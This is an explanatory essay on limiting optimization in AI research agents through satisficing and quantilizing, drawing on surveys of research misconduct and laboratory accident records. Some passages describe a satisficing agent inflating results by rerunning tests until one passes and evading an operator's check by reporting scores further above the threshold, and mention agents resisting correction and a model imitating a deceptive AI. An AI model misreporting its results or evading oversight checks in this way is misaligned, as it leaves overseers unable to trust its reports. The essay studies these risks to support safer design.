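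Researchers don't yet know which of the two goals an agent would learn. Maier and colleagues note that deep learning favours simple patterns, and "as high as possible" may be simpler than a rule with a specific number. But training under a time limit could favour agents that stop early, even if the written objective has no upper bound. The habit of stopping that people see in deployed models could be an example of this. The gap between written and learned goals can therefore make an agent either more or less bounded than its developers intended.

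Maier and colleagues go further and conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization, because nobody can tell in advance how much would lead to a loss of control. The three errors alone don't establish this, since a classifier that mislabels one photograph in a million also fails to satisfy its objective exactly. The conclusion also requires that strong optimization turns small gaps into serious ones, and that capable agents will tend to resist correction. They argue for both claims, but these are much less certain than the existence of some error. A low average error doesn't show that the gap is harmless, however. An agent that chose plan E in one problem out of a thousand would have a perfect record on a reward for reaching 8.

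Sampling rules avoid part of this difficulty because they run as ordinary code outside the network. A program that ranks 1,000 proposals and picks one at random from the best 100 will follow that rule whatever the network has learned. The network can still produce bad proposals, and the reward model can still misjudge them. If developers then train a new model to imitate the program's choices, as they do with best-of-n sampling to save computing, the new model has to learn the rule from examples.

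## How should the threshold be set?

Operators of a bounded research agent have to choose a minimum score for a satisficer or a fraction q for a quantilizer. The two settings are equivalent if the satisficer picks among passing plans in the same proportions as humans would. For example, if 20% of human plans score at least 8, a threshold of 8 is the same as q = 0.2.

| Threshold | q | Average score | Average harm | Score minus 0.1 × harm | Score minus 1 × harm |
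|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 4.95 | 1.49 | 4.80 | 3.46 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 6.90 | 2.98 | 6.60 | 3.92 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 8.26 | 7.45 | 7.51 | 0.81 |
| none | 0.1 | 8.51 | 14.9 | 7.02 | −6.39 |
| 9 | 0.05 | 9.02 | 29.8 | 6.04 | −20.8 |

No threshold matches q = 0.1, because that value of q falls partway through plan C, the careful new design.

A fixed threshold and a fixed q have different effects when problems get harder. Suppose a new material lowers every plan's score by one point. A satisficer with a threshold of 8 must now reject plan C, which now scores 7, and choose between cutting corners (D) and the forbidden line of inquiry (E). Its average harm rises from 7.45 to 29.8. A quantilizer with q = 0.2 accepts a lower score and does the same harm as before. A fixed threshold therefore suits operators who need a particular result, while a fixed q suits those who want to limit harm on problems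 of unknown difficulty.

### Putting a price on harm

Operators can choose q by deciding how many points they would give up to avoid one unit of harm. Call this price $w$. Let $S(q)$ be the quantilizer's average score and $k$ the average hidden harm of human practice, which is 1.49 in the example. The best q is the one that maximizes

$$S(q) - w\,\frac{k}{q}.$$

The formula uses the limit on harm, $k/q$, because the operators don't know which plans are harmful and so can't calculate the actual harm. The last two columns of the table apply the formula. The best q is 0.2 if a unit of harm subtracts 0.1 points, and 0.5 if it subtracts a whole point.

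The same formula applies to an agent that draws plans in human proportions until one passes. It draws $1/q$ plans on average, so if each draw loses the agent $wk$ points, the search loses it $wk/q$ on average. The agent should therefore behave like Simon's house seller would if every new offer cost a fee. It should keep drawing as long as one more draw would gain more than $wk$ points on average.

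At a price of 0.1, the fee is 0.149. An agent holding standard screening (B), which scores 6, would gain an average of 0.451 from one more draw, so it should keep looking. An agent holding plan C would gain only 0.051, so it should stop. At a price of 1, the fee is 1.49, and the agent should already stop at B.

This calculation also shows how precisely the operators need to know the price.

| Price of one unit of harm, in points | Best q | Matching threshold |
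|---|---|---|
| Above 1.31 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.30 to 1.31 | 0.5 | 6 |
| 0.034 to 0.30 | 0.2 | 8 |
| 0.0007 to 0.034 | 0.05 | 9 |
| Below 0.0007 | 0.001 | 10 |

Two people whose prices differ by a factor of eight could still agree on q = 0.2. With more plans to choose from, the ranges would be narrower.

Demski and Garrabrant describe a version that needs no price. The operators choose the largest average error they will accept, $r$, and set q to $k/r$. If $r$ is 7.45, q is 1.49/7.45 = 0.2. For a whole laboratory with $N$ projects a year and an annual limit of $R$, q has to be at least $Nk/R$. A laboratory with a limit of 149 could use q = 0.2 for 20 projects but would need q = 1 for 100, and with more than 100 even pure imitation would exceed the limit.

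An annual limit on harm is easier to explain to the public than a price, but it doesn't account for how much accepting more harm improves the score. Operators with a limit of 7.45 would use q = 0.2 even if q = 0.5 gave almost the same score.

### Why the estimate of harm is the weak point

Demski and Garrabrant ask how anyone would estimate the average error or choose the acceptable risk. Estimating the average error is the more serious problem for research, because rare events can cause most of the average harm, as they do with plan E.

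Operators who examine 100 past projects will probably find no example of E and estimate $k$ at 0.49. With harm weighted at 0.1, the formula gives a value of 8.04 for q = 0.05 and 8.01 for q = 0.2, so they choose q = 0.05. But if the agent learned from the whole record of human practice, including the rare projects that the operators didn't examine, its average harm is 29.8, four times the 7.45 it would have been at q = 0.2, even though the operators followed the right rule.

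The operators would need to examine about 3,000 projects to have a 95% chance of finding even one case of E. They could instead allow for cases they might have missed. If they found no case of E in 100 projects, its true rate could still be as high as 3% by a standard statistical bound. At a harm of 1000 per case, that would put $k$ at about 30, and the formula would give q = 1, which is pure imitation. The same 100 projects therefore support q = 0.05 or q = 1, depending on how the operators treat events they haven't seen. They would also have to guess how harmful such an event would be.

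Estimating how much harm real research does requires evidence on human practice. But the formula is useful even with a poor estimate, because operators can use it to see which number to worry about. Doubling $k$ has the same effect on the best $q$ as doubling the weight given to harm.

### Stopping where the score and the true value separate

Operators could set the threshold without estimating harm in advance by starting low, raising it in steps and stopping when the results get worse. An example shows why there is often a best place to stop. Suppose the true values of plans follow a bell curve around 5 with a standard deviation of 1. The score is accurate except for one plan in 1,000, chosen at random, for which faulty equipment records a score of 20.

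| Threshold | Share of passing plans with a false score | Average true value of passing plans |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6% | 6.5 |
| 7 | 4% | 7.3 |
| 7.5 | 14% | 7.4 |
| 8 | 43% | 6.9 |
| 9 | 97% | 5.1 |

Raising the threshold helps at first because it removes mediocre plans. Above about 7.5, good plans become so rare that the false scores pull the average down, and at 9 nearly every plan that passes does so because of the fault.

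The best threshold depends on how common the faults are. If they affected one plan in 10,000, the best threshold would be about 8.1, with an average true value of 8.1. Operators who used that threshold when the rate was one in 1,000 would get an average of only 6.7. To find the best threshold by trial, they need a way to measure true value that doesn't use the faulty equipment.

Trials also miss rare disasters. Suppose the operators of the electrolyte agent try q = 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 in turn and carefully inspect 20 projects at each level. They have about a 70% chance of never seeing plan E, and if they do see it, the agent has already done the harm.

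Demski and Garrabrant give a more general reason for caution by dividing Goodhart's law into four kinds of failure.

- Regressional: the score is an imperfect guide, so the highest-scoring options are partly lucky. A basketball team that picks players by height gets good players on average, but they are less good than their height suggests.
- Causal: raising the score doesn't raise what it normally goes with. People carry umbrellas when it rains, but carrying one doesn't make it rain.
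- Extremal: very high scores occur under conditions where the usual relationship no longer holds.
- Adversarial: something in the system manipulates the score on purpose.

They say these failures tend to appear roughly in this order as optimization gets stronger. A trial at a low threshold might therefore reveal some bad luck and a few mistaken causes but give no warning of the later failures. They describe the acceptable risk level in quantilizing as a knob that seems to improve performance as people turn it, until the system fails, perhaps suddenly.

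Operators can correct for ordinary luck if they know how noisy the score is. Suppose plans' true scores vary around 5 with a standard deviation of 2, and the measurement adds an error with a standard deviation of 1. A plan that measures 8 then has an expected true score of 7.4, so an operator who wants a true score of 8 should set the threshold at 8.75. This correction doesn't change a quantilizer's choice if every plan's score is equally noisy, because the ranking stays the same. Demski and Garrabrant warn that such corrections are only as reliable as the assumptions about how errors arise, and that those assumptions are hardest to trust at extreme scores.

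### Levels that move with experience

When no plan meets the threshold, the satisficing agent that Shinriki and colleagues studied never settles. They simulated 1,000 runs with eight slot machines, each with a success rate drawn at random between 0 and 1, and fixed the threshold at 1.0, which in practice no machine reaches. The agent's average losses, compared with always playing the best machine, grew linearly throughout the simulation.

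The version that adjusts its threshold did much better. As evidence grew that the other machines were worse than the best one so far, it moved the threshold closer to the best machine's average. If the better of two machines pays out 80% of the time and the other 50%, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.95 after five tries of the worse machine, 0.84 after ten and 0.80 after twenty. The agent recalculates each time from the original threshold, so it can never exceed the one its operators set.

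That ceiling is useful for a research agent, but the rest of the method is less reassuring. The threshold ends up close to the average of the best option the agent has found, and the agent then keeps choosing that option, as a maximizer with the same information would. Shinriki and colleagues define the "optimal" threshold as the midpoint between the best and second-best options, so only the best one passes. For the five electrolyte plans, the midpoint is 9.5 and the one that passes is plan E.

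They measured losses against the best machine to compare satisficers with a standard maximizing algorithm. They also mention a measure of loss that counts only shortfalls below the threshold, which is closer to what operators of a bounded agent want. Their experiments covered only yes-or-no rewards with fixed success rates, and they don't claim that their adjustment is the best possible.

Thresholds that rise are more dangerous. In Simon's account, people raise their aspiration level when satisfactory options are easy to find and lower it when they are hard to find. He saw that this would tend to leave few satisfactory options, which suited his aim of explaining how people settle on a choice. For a research agent, it means that success leads to a stricter threshold, for example if the operators ask each batch of projects to do at least as well as the average of the last.

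| Batch | Threshold | Plans that pass | Average score | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | A, B, C, D, E | 4.95 | 1.49 |
| 2 | 4.95 | B, C, D, E | 6.90 | 2.98 |
| 3 | 6.90 | C, D, E | 8.26 | 7.45 |
| 4 | 8.26 | D, E | 9.02 | 29.8 |
| 5 | 9.02 | E | 10 | 1000 |

Each request seems modest because the agent has already reached that average. By the fifth batch, only the forbidden line of inquiry meets the threshold.

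Simon's rule also lets the level fall, which limits the creep. To find plan E by drawing from human practice, the agent would have to consider about 1,000 plans. A person would give up long before that and settle for less. If the level falls whenever a search takes more than about ten tries, it will stay near the point where one plan in ten passes, or q = 0.1. A person's patience therefore sets a rough lower limit on q. But an agent that can draft 10,000 plans in an afternoon has no such limit, and its level can keep rising as computing gets cheaper.

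Learning algorithms can also satisfice without a fixed score. In *Satisficing Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam, Gummadi and colleagues (2024) built an agent that weighs how far an action falls short of the best one against how much the agent would have to learn to identify it. A single setting controls this balance, and changing it produced a wide range of satisficing behaviour in small grid worlds. One drawback they list is that someone has to tune the setting separately for each problem.

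Their agent also shows that a lower standard isn't always safer. If its only goal is to have little to learn, it chooses among all actions with equal probability. That is harmless in a grid world, but in the electrolyte example it gives an average harm of 202 across the five plans, compared with 1.49 for human practice. A quantilizer with q fully relaxed, by contrast, acts as people do, so it is as safe as they are.

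### Discarding the very top

If the worst plans have the highest scores, operators could tell the agent to discard the top of the ranking and draw from just below it. In the example with faulty equipment, discarding every plan that scores above 12 would remove the false scores. The operators could then raise the threshold to 9 and get an average true value of 9.2 instead of 5.1.

Trimming also works well on the five plans. A quantilizer with q = 0.2 that drops the top 0.1% of human practice never chooses plan E. Its average score falls by only about 0.01, while its average harm falls from 7.45 to 2.5. If it drops the top 5%, it always chooses plan C, which scores 8 and does no harm.

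These figures depend on where the harm is. A quantilizer that discards the top fraction $t$ draws from a smaller pool, so its limit on harm rises from $k/q$ to $k/(q-t)$. For $q = 0.2$ and $t = 0.05$, the limit rises from 7.45 to 9.93. The agent would reach that limit if all the harm in human practice came from plan C. Operators who trim are assuming that the harm lies at the top. If they don't know where it lies, trimming weakens their guarantee.

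Discarding a top score as a probable error is reasonable when the score looks impossible. If a test cell appears to survive more cycles than its chemistry should allow, a broken counter is a better explanation than a very good electrolyte. Discarding is less reasonable when the score is only unusual, because breakthroughs also produce unusual scores, and an agent that always discards the top 0.1% will lose some of the best ideas in its field.

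Someone who knew exactly how true values and errors were distributed could calculate the single best position in the ranking. The agent could then always take the plan at that position instead of choosing at random. But small mistakes about the errors can move that position a long way, as the difference between one fault in 1,000 and one in 10,000 did.

### A proof that a good limit exists

Marklund and colleagues prove a result they call Goldilocks' law, which says that a score containing very little information about what people want can still be useful if the agent doesn't pursue it too hard. Their agent starts from a set of "uninformed" policies, which are the best ones available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the designer's preferences. It then maximizes

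$$\lambda \times \text{expected proxy score} - \text{KL divergence from the starting policies},$$

where $\lambda$ measures the pressure to optimize. At $\lambda = 0$, the agent keeps the starting policies, which are useless but safe. The theorem says that for some score and some $\lambda$ above zero, the agent does better than this on average. In their model, performance counts as catastrophic only if it falls below a safety threshold set no higher than the starting level, so an agent that beats that level also avoids catastrophe.

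The proof has three steps.

1. Take a score that consists of a small fraction of the true reward plus a large amount of random noise. It can contain as little information as we like.
2. Increase $\lambda$ slightly from zero. The agent shifts some probability towards policies with higher scores. The noise is unrelated to true value, so on average it neither helps nor hurts.
3. What remains is the small fraction of true reward, which makes the shift an improvement as long as some starting policies are really better than others.

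The theorem assumes finitely many policies and outcomes, an agent that knows how its environment works, and starting policies that sometimes differ in true value. These are mild assumptions for a mathematical model. The larger limitation is that the proof relies on a score chosen to have errors independent of the true reward, while operators have to work with the score they have.

For any given score, a slight push helps only if the score and the true value tend to rise together among the starting policies. In the electrolyte example, they don't if human practice is the starting point and each unit of harm takes one point off the true value. Plan E then has the highest score and by far the lowest true value, so even a slight push makes things worse on average. If each unit of harm took off only 0.1 points, a slight push would help. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 improves on human practice in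 both cases, because it can't make plan E more than twice as common.

The theorem also doesn't establish how large $\lambda$ can safely be. Marklund and colleagues note that developers already limit optimization by keeping a model close to a base policy or by limiting how long it learns from its environment (early stopping), but that both methods also limit how much value a system can produce. They would prefer a method that reduces risk without limiting value, and suggest that the designer could keep correcting the score while the agent works. The choice of threshold would then matter less, provided the designer makes the corrections before harm occurs.

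### People game thresholds too

Many scientists already work to a threshold. By convention, a result counts as statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05, which means that data at least as extreme would turn up less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect. Researchers who have collected large numbers of published p-values, in fields such as psychology and economics, have often found a cluster just below 0.05. The likeliest reason is that some researchers adjust their analyses until the result passes. Journals' preference for significant results explains why few published values are above the threshold, but not why values just below it would be more common than slightly smaller ones.

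A satisficing agent could do the same without intending to deceive. Suppose it tests standard screening, which has a true score of 6, and measured scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point. A single run has a 2.3% chance of reaching 8. If the agent repeats the test up to thirty times and reports the first run that passes, it has a 50% chance of reporting a pass. Fixing the number of runs in advance and requiring a fresh test of any plan that passes would remove most of this advantage.

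A maximizer has the same incentive to inflate its result at every score, because higher is always better, but a satisficer has no reason to inflate a result that already passes. A satisficer's inflated scores should therefore bunch just above the threshold. Operators with records from many projects can look for that pattern, as people do with published p-values. If a threshold of 8 produces many results between 8.0 and 8.1 and few between 7.9 and 8.0, some of the results just above 8 are probably inflated. An agent that knows about this check can evade it by reporting a score further above the threshold, such as 8.4.

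### What caution costs

All of these methods give up some performance. We can measure in bits how much selection a quantilizer is allowed, with each bit halving the pool of options. A quantilizer adds about $\log_2(1/q)$ bits of selection to human practice, which is 1 bit for q = 0.5, 3.3 bits for q = 0.1 and 10 bits for q = 0.001. Reliably singling out a plan that one researcher in a million would choose takes about 20 bits, so q would have to be one in a million, and the limit on harm would then be a million times the human average.

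Critics of quantilizing have used this to argue that it is no better than the older idea of letting a powerful optimizer output only a few bits. Imagine a long numbered list of plans drawn at random from the base distribution. One plan in $2^n$ belongs to the top fraction $2^{-n}$, so the first such plan will probably appear within the first few multiples of $2^n$ entries. Writing down its position takes only slightly more than $n$ bits. An optimizer that outputs $n$ bits plus a small constant can therefore do about as well as a quantilizer with $q = 2^{-n}$.

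The comparison is fair for the score, but safety depends on what the list contains. If its entries come from human practice, choosing the best of $2^n$ of them is best-of-n sampling, which has much the same limit on harm as the quantilizer. If they are arbitrary computer programs, nobody trusts the base distribution, and neither method is safe. The argument shows that moderate values of q allow very little selection, so most of a quantilizer's quality has to come from the people it imitates.

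In the electrolyte example, the first bit is the most valuable. Lowering q from 1 to 0.5 adds almost 2 points to the average score and 1.49 to the harm. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.05 also takes one bit, but adds 14.9 to the harm and only half a point to the score.

Breakthroughs may not follow this pattern, since one can be worth more than thousands of ordinary results. If one researcher in a million would have the crucial idea, and the score ranks it near the top, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will have it once in 100,000 projects, which is ten times the human rate but still very rare. Running a hundred times as many projects as the human researchers did would produce a thousand times as many such breakthroughs a year, and up to a thousand times as much harm. In a field where one discovery could save millions of lives, operators might reasonably accept a lower q than the average scores suggest.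 They would need to believe that the discovery is more likely than a disaster of similar size, though both are too rare to estimate from past projects.

Competition pushes q down even when no breakthrough is at stake. Suppose two laboratories work on the same battery problem, and the one with the higher-scoring result wins the contract, with ties decided by a coin toss. If both use q = 0.2, each wins half the time and causes an average harm of 7.45. If one switches to q = 0.05, it wins about 87% of the time, and its average harm rises to 29.8. The other laboratory then has the same reason to switch, and once it does, each wins half the time again but causes four times as much harm as at the start.

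Whether a laboratory would switch depends on how much of the loss from harm it bears. Suppose the contract is worth 10 points and each unit of harm causes a loss of 0.1 points. Switching first raises the laboratory's expected winnings by about 3.7 points and the expected loss from harm by about 2.2, so the laboratory gains even if it bears the whole loss. At 0.2 points per unit, it would lose by switching if it bore the whole loss. If most of the harm falls on other people, the loss per unit would have to be much higher to discourage switching.

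Both laboratories would be better off if they agreed on a minimum for q. Each would still win half the time, and the total harm would stay at 14.9 instead of rising to 59.6. But each would need a way to check the other's setting, which is a single number that someone can change in the program between inspections.

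## How safe is human research practice as a starting point?

A quantilizer's limit on harm is a multiple of the average harm people do, so it offers little protection if human practice is already dangerous. The five electrolyte plans came with exact shares and harms, but for real research operators would have to estimate both, and the records they would use often make research look safer than it is.

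### What the base distribution would consist of

Taylor's theorem needs a record of what researchers do, including the projects they abandon, and nobody has a complete one. Operators could collect laboratory notebooks, equipment logs and code, but these have gaps. In *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues, 2022), 14.5% of the academics surveyed in the Netherlands said they frequently kept inadequate notes.

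Published papers are easier to collect, but they leave out a lot of the work. In the same survey, 17.5% of researchers said they frequently failed to submit valid negative studies for publication, including 25.3% of those in the natural and engineering sciences. 17% said they frequently disclosed too little about their studies' flaws. *Negativland*, an article about psychology's bias against null findings, cites a survey in which 67% of 2,155 American psychologists admitted to selectively reporting studies that "worked".

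These gaps can make an imitator more dangerous than the people it imitates. Suppose 100 chemists notice that a test cell is overheating. Ninety abandon the experiment, while ten carry on, get a result and publish it. Every chemist in the published record carried on, so an agent that learned from that record would do so too, ten times as often as real chemists. For rarer acts, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could add another factor of ten, making the act a hundred times as frequent as it is among real chemists. Papers also tend to leave out routine precautions, such as having a colleague stand by with a fire extinguisher.

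A language model trained on research writing gives developers a base distribution they can sample from immediately. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, suggests giving such a model a task and prompting it to answer as a good person who wants to accomplish the task. The prompt also fits someone who only thinks they are good, so the model may write that person's plan instead. Adding "extremely capable" to the prompt should produce better plans but also raises the odds of a bad outcome, such as when a biologist's beneficial invention happens to make engineered pandemics more likely.

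The model predicts what people would write, which may differ from what they would do. It has also learned from fiction, press releases and arguments about research. Cohen and colleagues showed that an imitator may give some probability to plans that no person would choose. One commenter on the forum post thought unsafe training data was a bigger problem than the safety lost by selecting harder.

### How often researchers fabricate results or cut corners

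Estimates of scientific fraud depend heavily on how people look for it. In *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?*, Fanelli (2009) collected earlier figures and pooled surveys that asked scientists about their own and their colleagues' conduct.

| How people looked | What they found |
|---|---|
| Cases confirmed by the US government | Fraud by one scientist in 100,000, or one in 10,000 by another count |
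| Papers retracted for misconduct | 0.02% of papers in PubMed, a medical database |
| Checks of images in papers sent to a cell biology journal | Improper manipulation in 1% of papers |
| Routine audits by the US Food and Drug Administration | Serious misconduct by 2% of clinical investigators |
| Asking scientists about themselves | 1.97% had fabricated, falsified or modified data at least once |
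| Asking scientists about colleagues | 14.12% knew of a colleague who had falsified data |

The last figure is not a rate of fraud, because several people may know about the same case. But even the self-reported rate is about 200 to 2,000 times the confirmed one. Operators who relied on confirmed cases might put the rate at one in 10,000 and conclude that q = 0.01 would keep fraud below 1%. If the true rate were 2%, the formula would give a useless limit of 200%.

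Newer surveys disagree as well. Gopalakrishna and colleagues received 6,813 completed questionnaires and estimated that 8.3% of researchers had fabricated or falsified something in the previous three years. They asked about fabrication and falsification using randomized response, in which chance partly determines each answer, so no single answer shows what the respondent did. *Questionable Research Practices and Misconduct Among Norwegian Researchers* (Kaiser, Drivdal and colleagues, 2021) found that only 0.2–0.3% of 7,291 respondents admitted to fabrication, falsification or plagiarism.

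Randomized response gave the Dutch researchers extra confidentiality, which may have made them more honest, but it also makes estimates less precise, and some people may have misunderstood the procedure. In both surveys fewer than a quarter of the people invited seem to have replied (the Dutch team could calculate a rate only for the universities that supported the survey), and those who reply may differ from those who don't. A thirtyfold difference in the human rate matters to a quantilizer's operators because it changes the limit on harm by the same factor.

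Less serious practices are far more common. In the Dutch survey, 51.3% of researchers frequently engaged in at least one of eleven questionable practices, such as citing selectively or supervising junior colleagues too little. "Frequently" meant at least 5 on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always).

Such figures describe researchers, but a base distribution over projects needs rates per project. Schneider, Allum and colleagues (2024), in *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?*, say that people often confuse how many researchers have used a practice with how prevalent it is. Their survey of 3,402 researchers in Denmark and 1,307 in four other countries found that many had used questionable practices, but not systematically. If 8.3% of researchers fabricated or falsified something once in three years, and each did 15 projects in that time, the rate would be about 0.55% per project. A quantilizer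 with q = 0.1 would then do so in at most 5.5% of projects.

### Accidents in laboratories

*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) documents 309 infections among people in laboratories, eight of them fatal, and 16 pathogen escapes, drawn from journals, databases and online reports. Procedural errors, such as mishandling samples or using the wrong protective equipment, caused 69.3% of the infections. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues) covers reports up to 2024 and documents 712 infections, including 276 in research laboratories. Three more years probably don't explain such a large increase, so the total may depend a lot on how reviewers search.

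Both reviews could count only reported accidents. Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* (2023) says that few countries require laboratories to report accidents and that the reported cases significantly understate the problem. Asking laboratories directly can reveal many more cases. Blacksell and colleagues mention a 1951 survey of about 5,000 laboratories that found 1,342 infections and 39 deaths, although laboratories were presumably more dangerous then.

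We also need to know how much work people did to turn a count of accidents into a rate. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* gives unusually good figures. From 2004 to 2010, the US Centers for Disease Control received 639 reports of releases, 11 of which involved infections. Nobody died or infected anyone else. In 2010, 10,639 American workers had approval to handle the pathogens and toxins concerned. If the number was similar in the other years, there was about one infection for every 6,800 years of work.

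A single event can change the average. Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues (2026), in *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, describe a 2019 outbreak of the bacterium *Brucella* in Lanzhou, China, and link it to expired disinfectant. By November 2020, the city's health authority had reported 10,528 cases, 34 times the number of infections in Blacksell and colleagues' worldwide review. Operators who had estimated the average harm from earlier records would have greatly underestimated it.

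### A dispute over whether to do the research at all

Nearly everyone agrees that fraud and accidents are harmful, but researchers disagree about whether some projects are harmful. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States reported that they had made the H5N1 bird flu virus transmissible between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for flu in people. The natural virus had killed over half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person.

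A government advisory panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, reviewed both papers before publication and voted unanimously that December to recommend publishing them only without the details needed to repeat the experiments. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, its main reason was that the possible benefits, such as vaccines and better monitoring of birds, did not justify the risk of misuse. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes that the board had no legal power to control publication. Both papers appeared in full in 2012, after the board considered revised versions.

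The rules came after the experiments. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* recounts that the board had proposed a framework for overseeing such work in 2007 and was still waiting for an official response when the dispute began. Flu researchers paused this kind of work in January 2012, initially for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. The White House issued a new policy on 29 March, which *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) describes as coming in the middle of the debate.

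*A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* points out that the US government funded both projects, and the teams sent their results to *Science* and *Nature*, two of the most prestigious journals. A quantilizer that ranked projects by novelty or expected citations would therefore probably put them near the top. If two flu projects in 10,000 were of this kind, an agent with q = 0.01 could choose one up to 2% of the time.

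Operators would also struggle to say how much harm to assign to them. Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, report that the debate later moved largely from deliberate misuse to accidents. A 2011 estimate that counted only misuse would have left out accidents, which later became the main concern.

### Why a high score may go with bad practice

Researchers who fabricate a result can make it as striking as they like, so a score that rewards novelty or citations could favour fabrication over honest work.

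Suppose that 5% of studies involve manipulated data, and that 40% of these reach the top tenth for novelty, compared with 8.4% of honest studies. A quantilizer that samples from that top tenth (q = 0.1) would then choose a manipulated study 0.05 × 0.4 / 0.1 = 20% of the time, four times as often as people do. Quantilizing can also make milder bad practices more common. Not reporting flaws or negative results makes a paper look stronger, and skipping notes and safety training leaves more time to write papers.

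The Dutch survey gives some support to this idea. Researchers who felt more pressure to publish were more likely to engage frequently in questionable practices. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on pressure had 1.22 times the odds, which would be enough to raise the share from 51% to about 56%. The association is modest, and the survey found no clear link between publication pressure and outright fabrication or falsification. It also measured everything at one time, so it can't show that pressure caused the behaviour.

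Some bad practices should lower a score. An unsuitable research design often produces nothing of interest, so a quantilizer would rarely choose one. PhD candidates and junior researchers engaged in questionable practices more often than postdocs did, which Gopalakrishna and colleagues think may partly reflect inexperience and poor supervision rather than ambition. Counting a result only after a separate laboratory had repeated it would also help, because most fabricated results would then score badly. Citations are a poor substitute, because a false result can collect many before anyone tries to repeat it.

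### One grave event in 100,000 projects

Suppose one human project in 100,000 causes grave harm, such as a serious outbreak. Under the 1/q limit, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could cause such harm in up to one project in 1,000. If agents carry out 10,000 projects a year, they could cause up to ten such events a year on average, compared with one every ten years for people doing the same number of projects.

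| q | Highest rate the limit allows | Most events expected in 10,000 projects | The same, if people recorded only one event in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 100 | 100 | 1,000 |

These are upper limits. The expected number would reach ten at q = 0.01 only if all the harmful projects ranked in the top 1%. Under-reporting matters because operators who believed the records would expect at most ten events at q = 0.01, when the true limit would be 100 (last column).

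Checking that the human rate is as low as one in 100,000 would be very hard, because operators would need about 300,000 projects without a grave event to be 95% confident of it. Even the American record of 2004 to 2010, which covers about 74,000 years of work without a death or an infection that spread, falls well short, because the true rate could still be as high as one in 25,000 years of work.

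### When ordinary acts have large long-run effects

Small choices may have enormous consequences much later. A chemist who tests one material before another might bring a discovery forward by a year, and that discovery might save a million lives or make a new weapon possible. Since nobody can tell which, we usually ignore such effects when we judge whether a project is safe.

Taylor pointed out that a far better predictor might show that many ordinary acts are very good and many others very bad. A quantilizer might then keep most of the harm and lose the benefits that offset it, as in the earlier example of replication and screening.

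Suppose every project eventually does either 1,000 units of good or 1,000 units of harm, with equal probability. The average harm is 500, so the limit for q = 0.1 is 5,000, which is useless as a guarantee because no project can do more than 1,000 units of harm. If the score is unrelated to these long-run effects, half of the agent's projects will be good and half bad, as with people. But if 60% of the top-scoring tenth are harmful, the agent will do 200 more units of harm than good per project on average.

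This is therefore a strong objection to relying on the guarantee, but it doesn't show that a quantilizer would do worse than people in practice. An agent that can't predict the long-run effects of projects can't choose projects for those effects, though it could still favour harmful ones by accident. For example, a score that rewards quick results might lead it to choose work that nobody had time to examine. Taylor left open how serious the problem is in practice.

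Some long-run benefits also depend on a person doing the work. A doctoral student who spends a year on routine replication learns to be a scientist, and may later make a discovery or notice a colleague's mistake. If an agent does the same replication, nobody gets this training, even if the agent imitates human researchers exactly (q = 1).

### People are slow, few and watched

Some of the safety of human research comes from the conditions in which people work. An experiment may take months, so colleagues have time to object. Few people have the skill and equipment to do the most dangerous work, and reviewers and safety officers examine some of it. An agent can copy the work without reproducing these conditions.

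The Dutch survey suggests that scrutiny reduces misconduct. Researchers who thought reviewers were likely to detect bad practice were less likely to report fabrication or falsification. An increase of one standard deviation in this belief was associated with a fall in the share reporting either one from 8.3% to a little over 5%. Part of this association could run the other way, since people who have fabricated results without getting caught have reason to think detection unlikely. In the H5N1 dispute, about 40 flu researchers were able to agree to stop work for a year, but such an agreement would be much harder to reach if thousands of agents in hundreds of companies could do the experiments.

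Checking would also have to grow with the amount of research. Suppose a laboratory does 100 projects a year, one of which is dangerous, and its safety staff have time to examine 50, chosen at random. They stop the dangerous project half the time, so an average of 0.5 gets through each year. Now suppose agents that imitate people exactly do 10,000 projects a year, 100 of which are dangerous. The same staff examine 50 and stop an average of 0.5 dangerous projects, so 99.5 get through. The laboratory does 100 times as much research but lets through 199 times as many dangerous projects.

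This weakness applies to every value of q, since the theorem assumes that a plan does the same harm whoever carries it out. Operators can deal with part of it by slowing the agents down or hiring more safety staff. Both would reduce the speed that makes research agents attractive.

### Doing better than any person

Operators may want discoveries that no human researcher could make, but a quantilizer can't provide them in a single choice because it only picks plans that people would sometimes choose. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes the extreme case, an agent that takes one sample from a model of good people. This agent is very unlikely to take over the world and equally unlikely to solve hard problems in quantum chemistry, because both are rare in the base distribution.

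Drawing more samples and keeping the best improves the results but moves the agent further from ordinary practice. The post describes a hypothetical model that writes as the best living biologist on the best day of their life, then as a biologist better than anyone alive, and eventually as a deceptive AI pretending to be a biologist. It concludes that quantilizing adds little to the underlying model, because any gain in power reduces safety.

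To produce one-in-a-million work reliably, the agent needs q to be one in a million. At the invented accident rate, the 1/q limit would then allow ten grave events per project, so the guarantee rules out nothing. Once q is as small as the human rate of grave harm, every project the agent chooses could be harmful.

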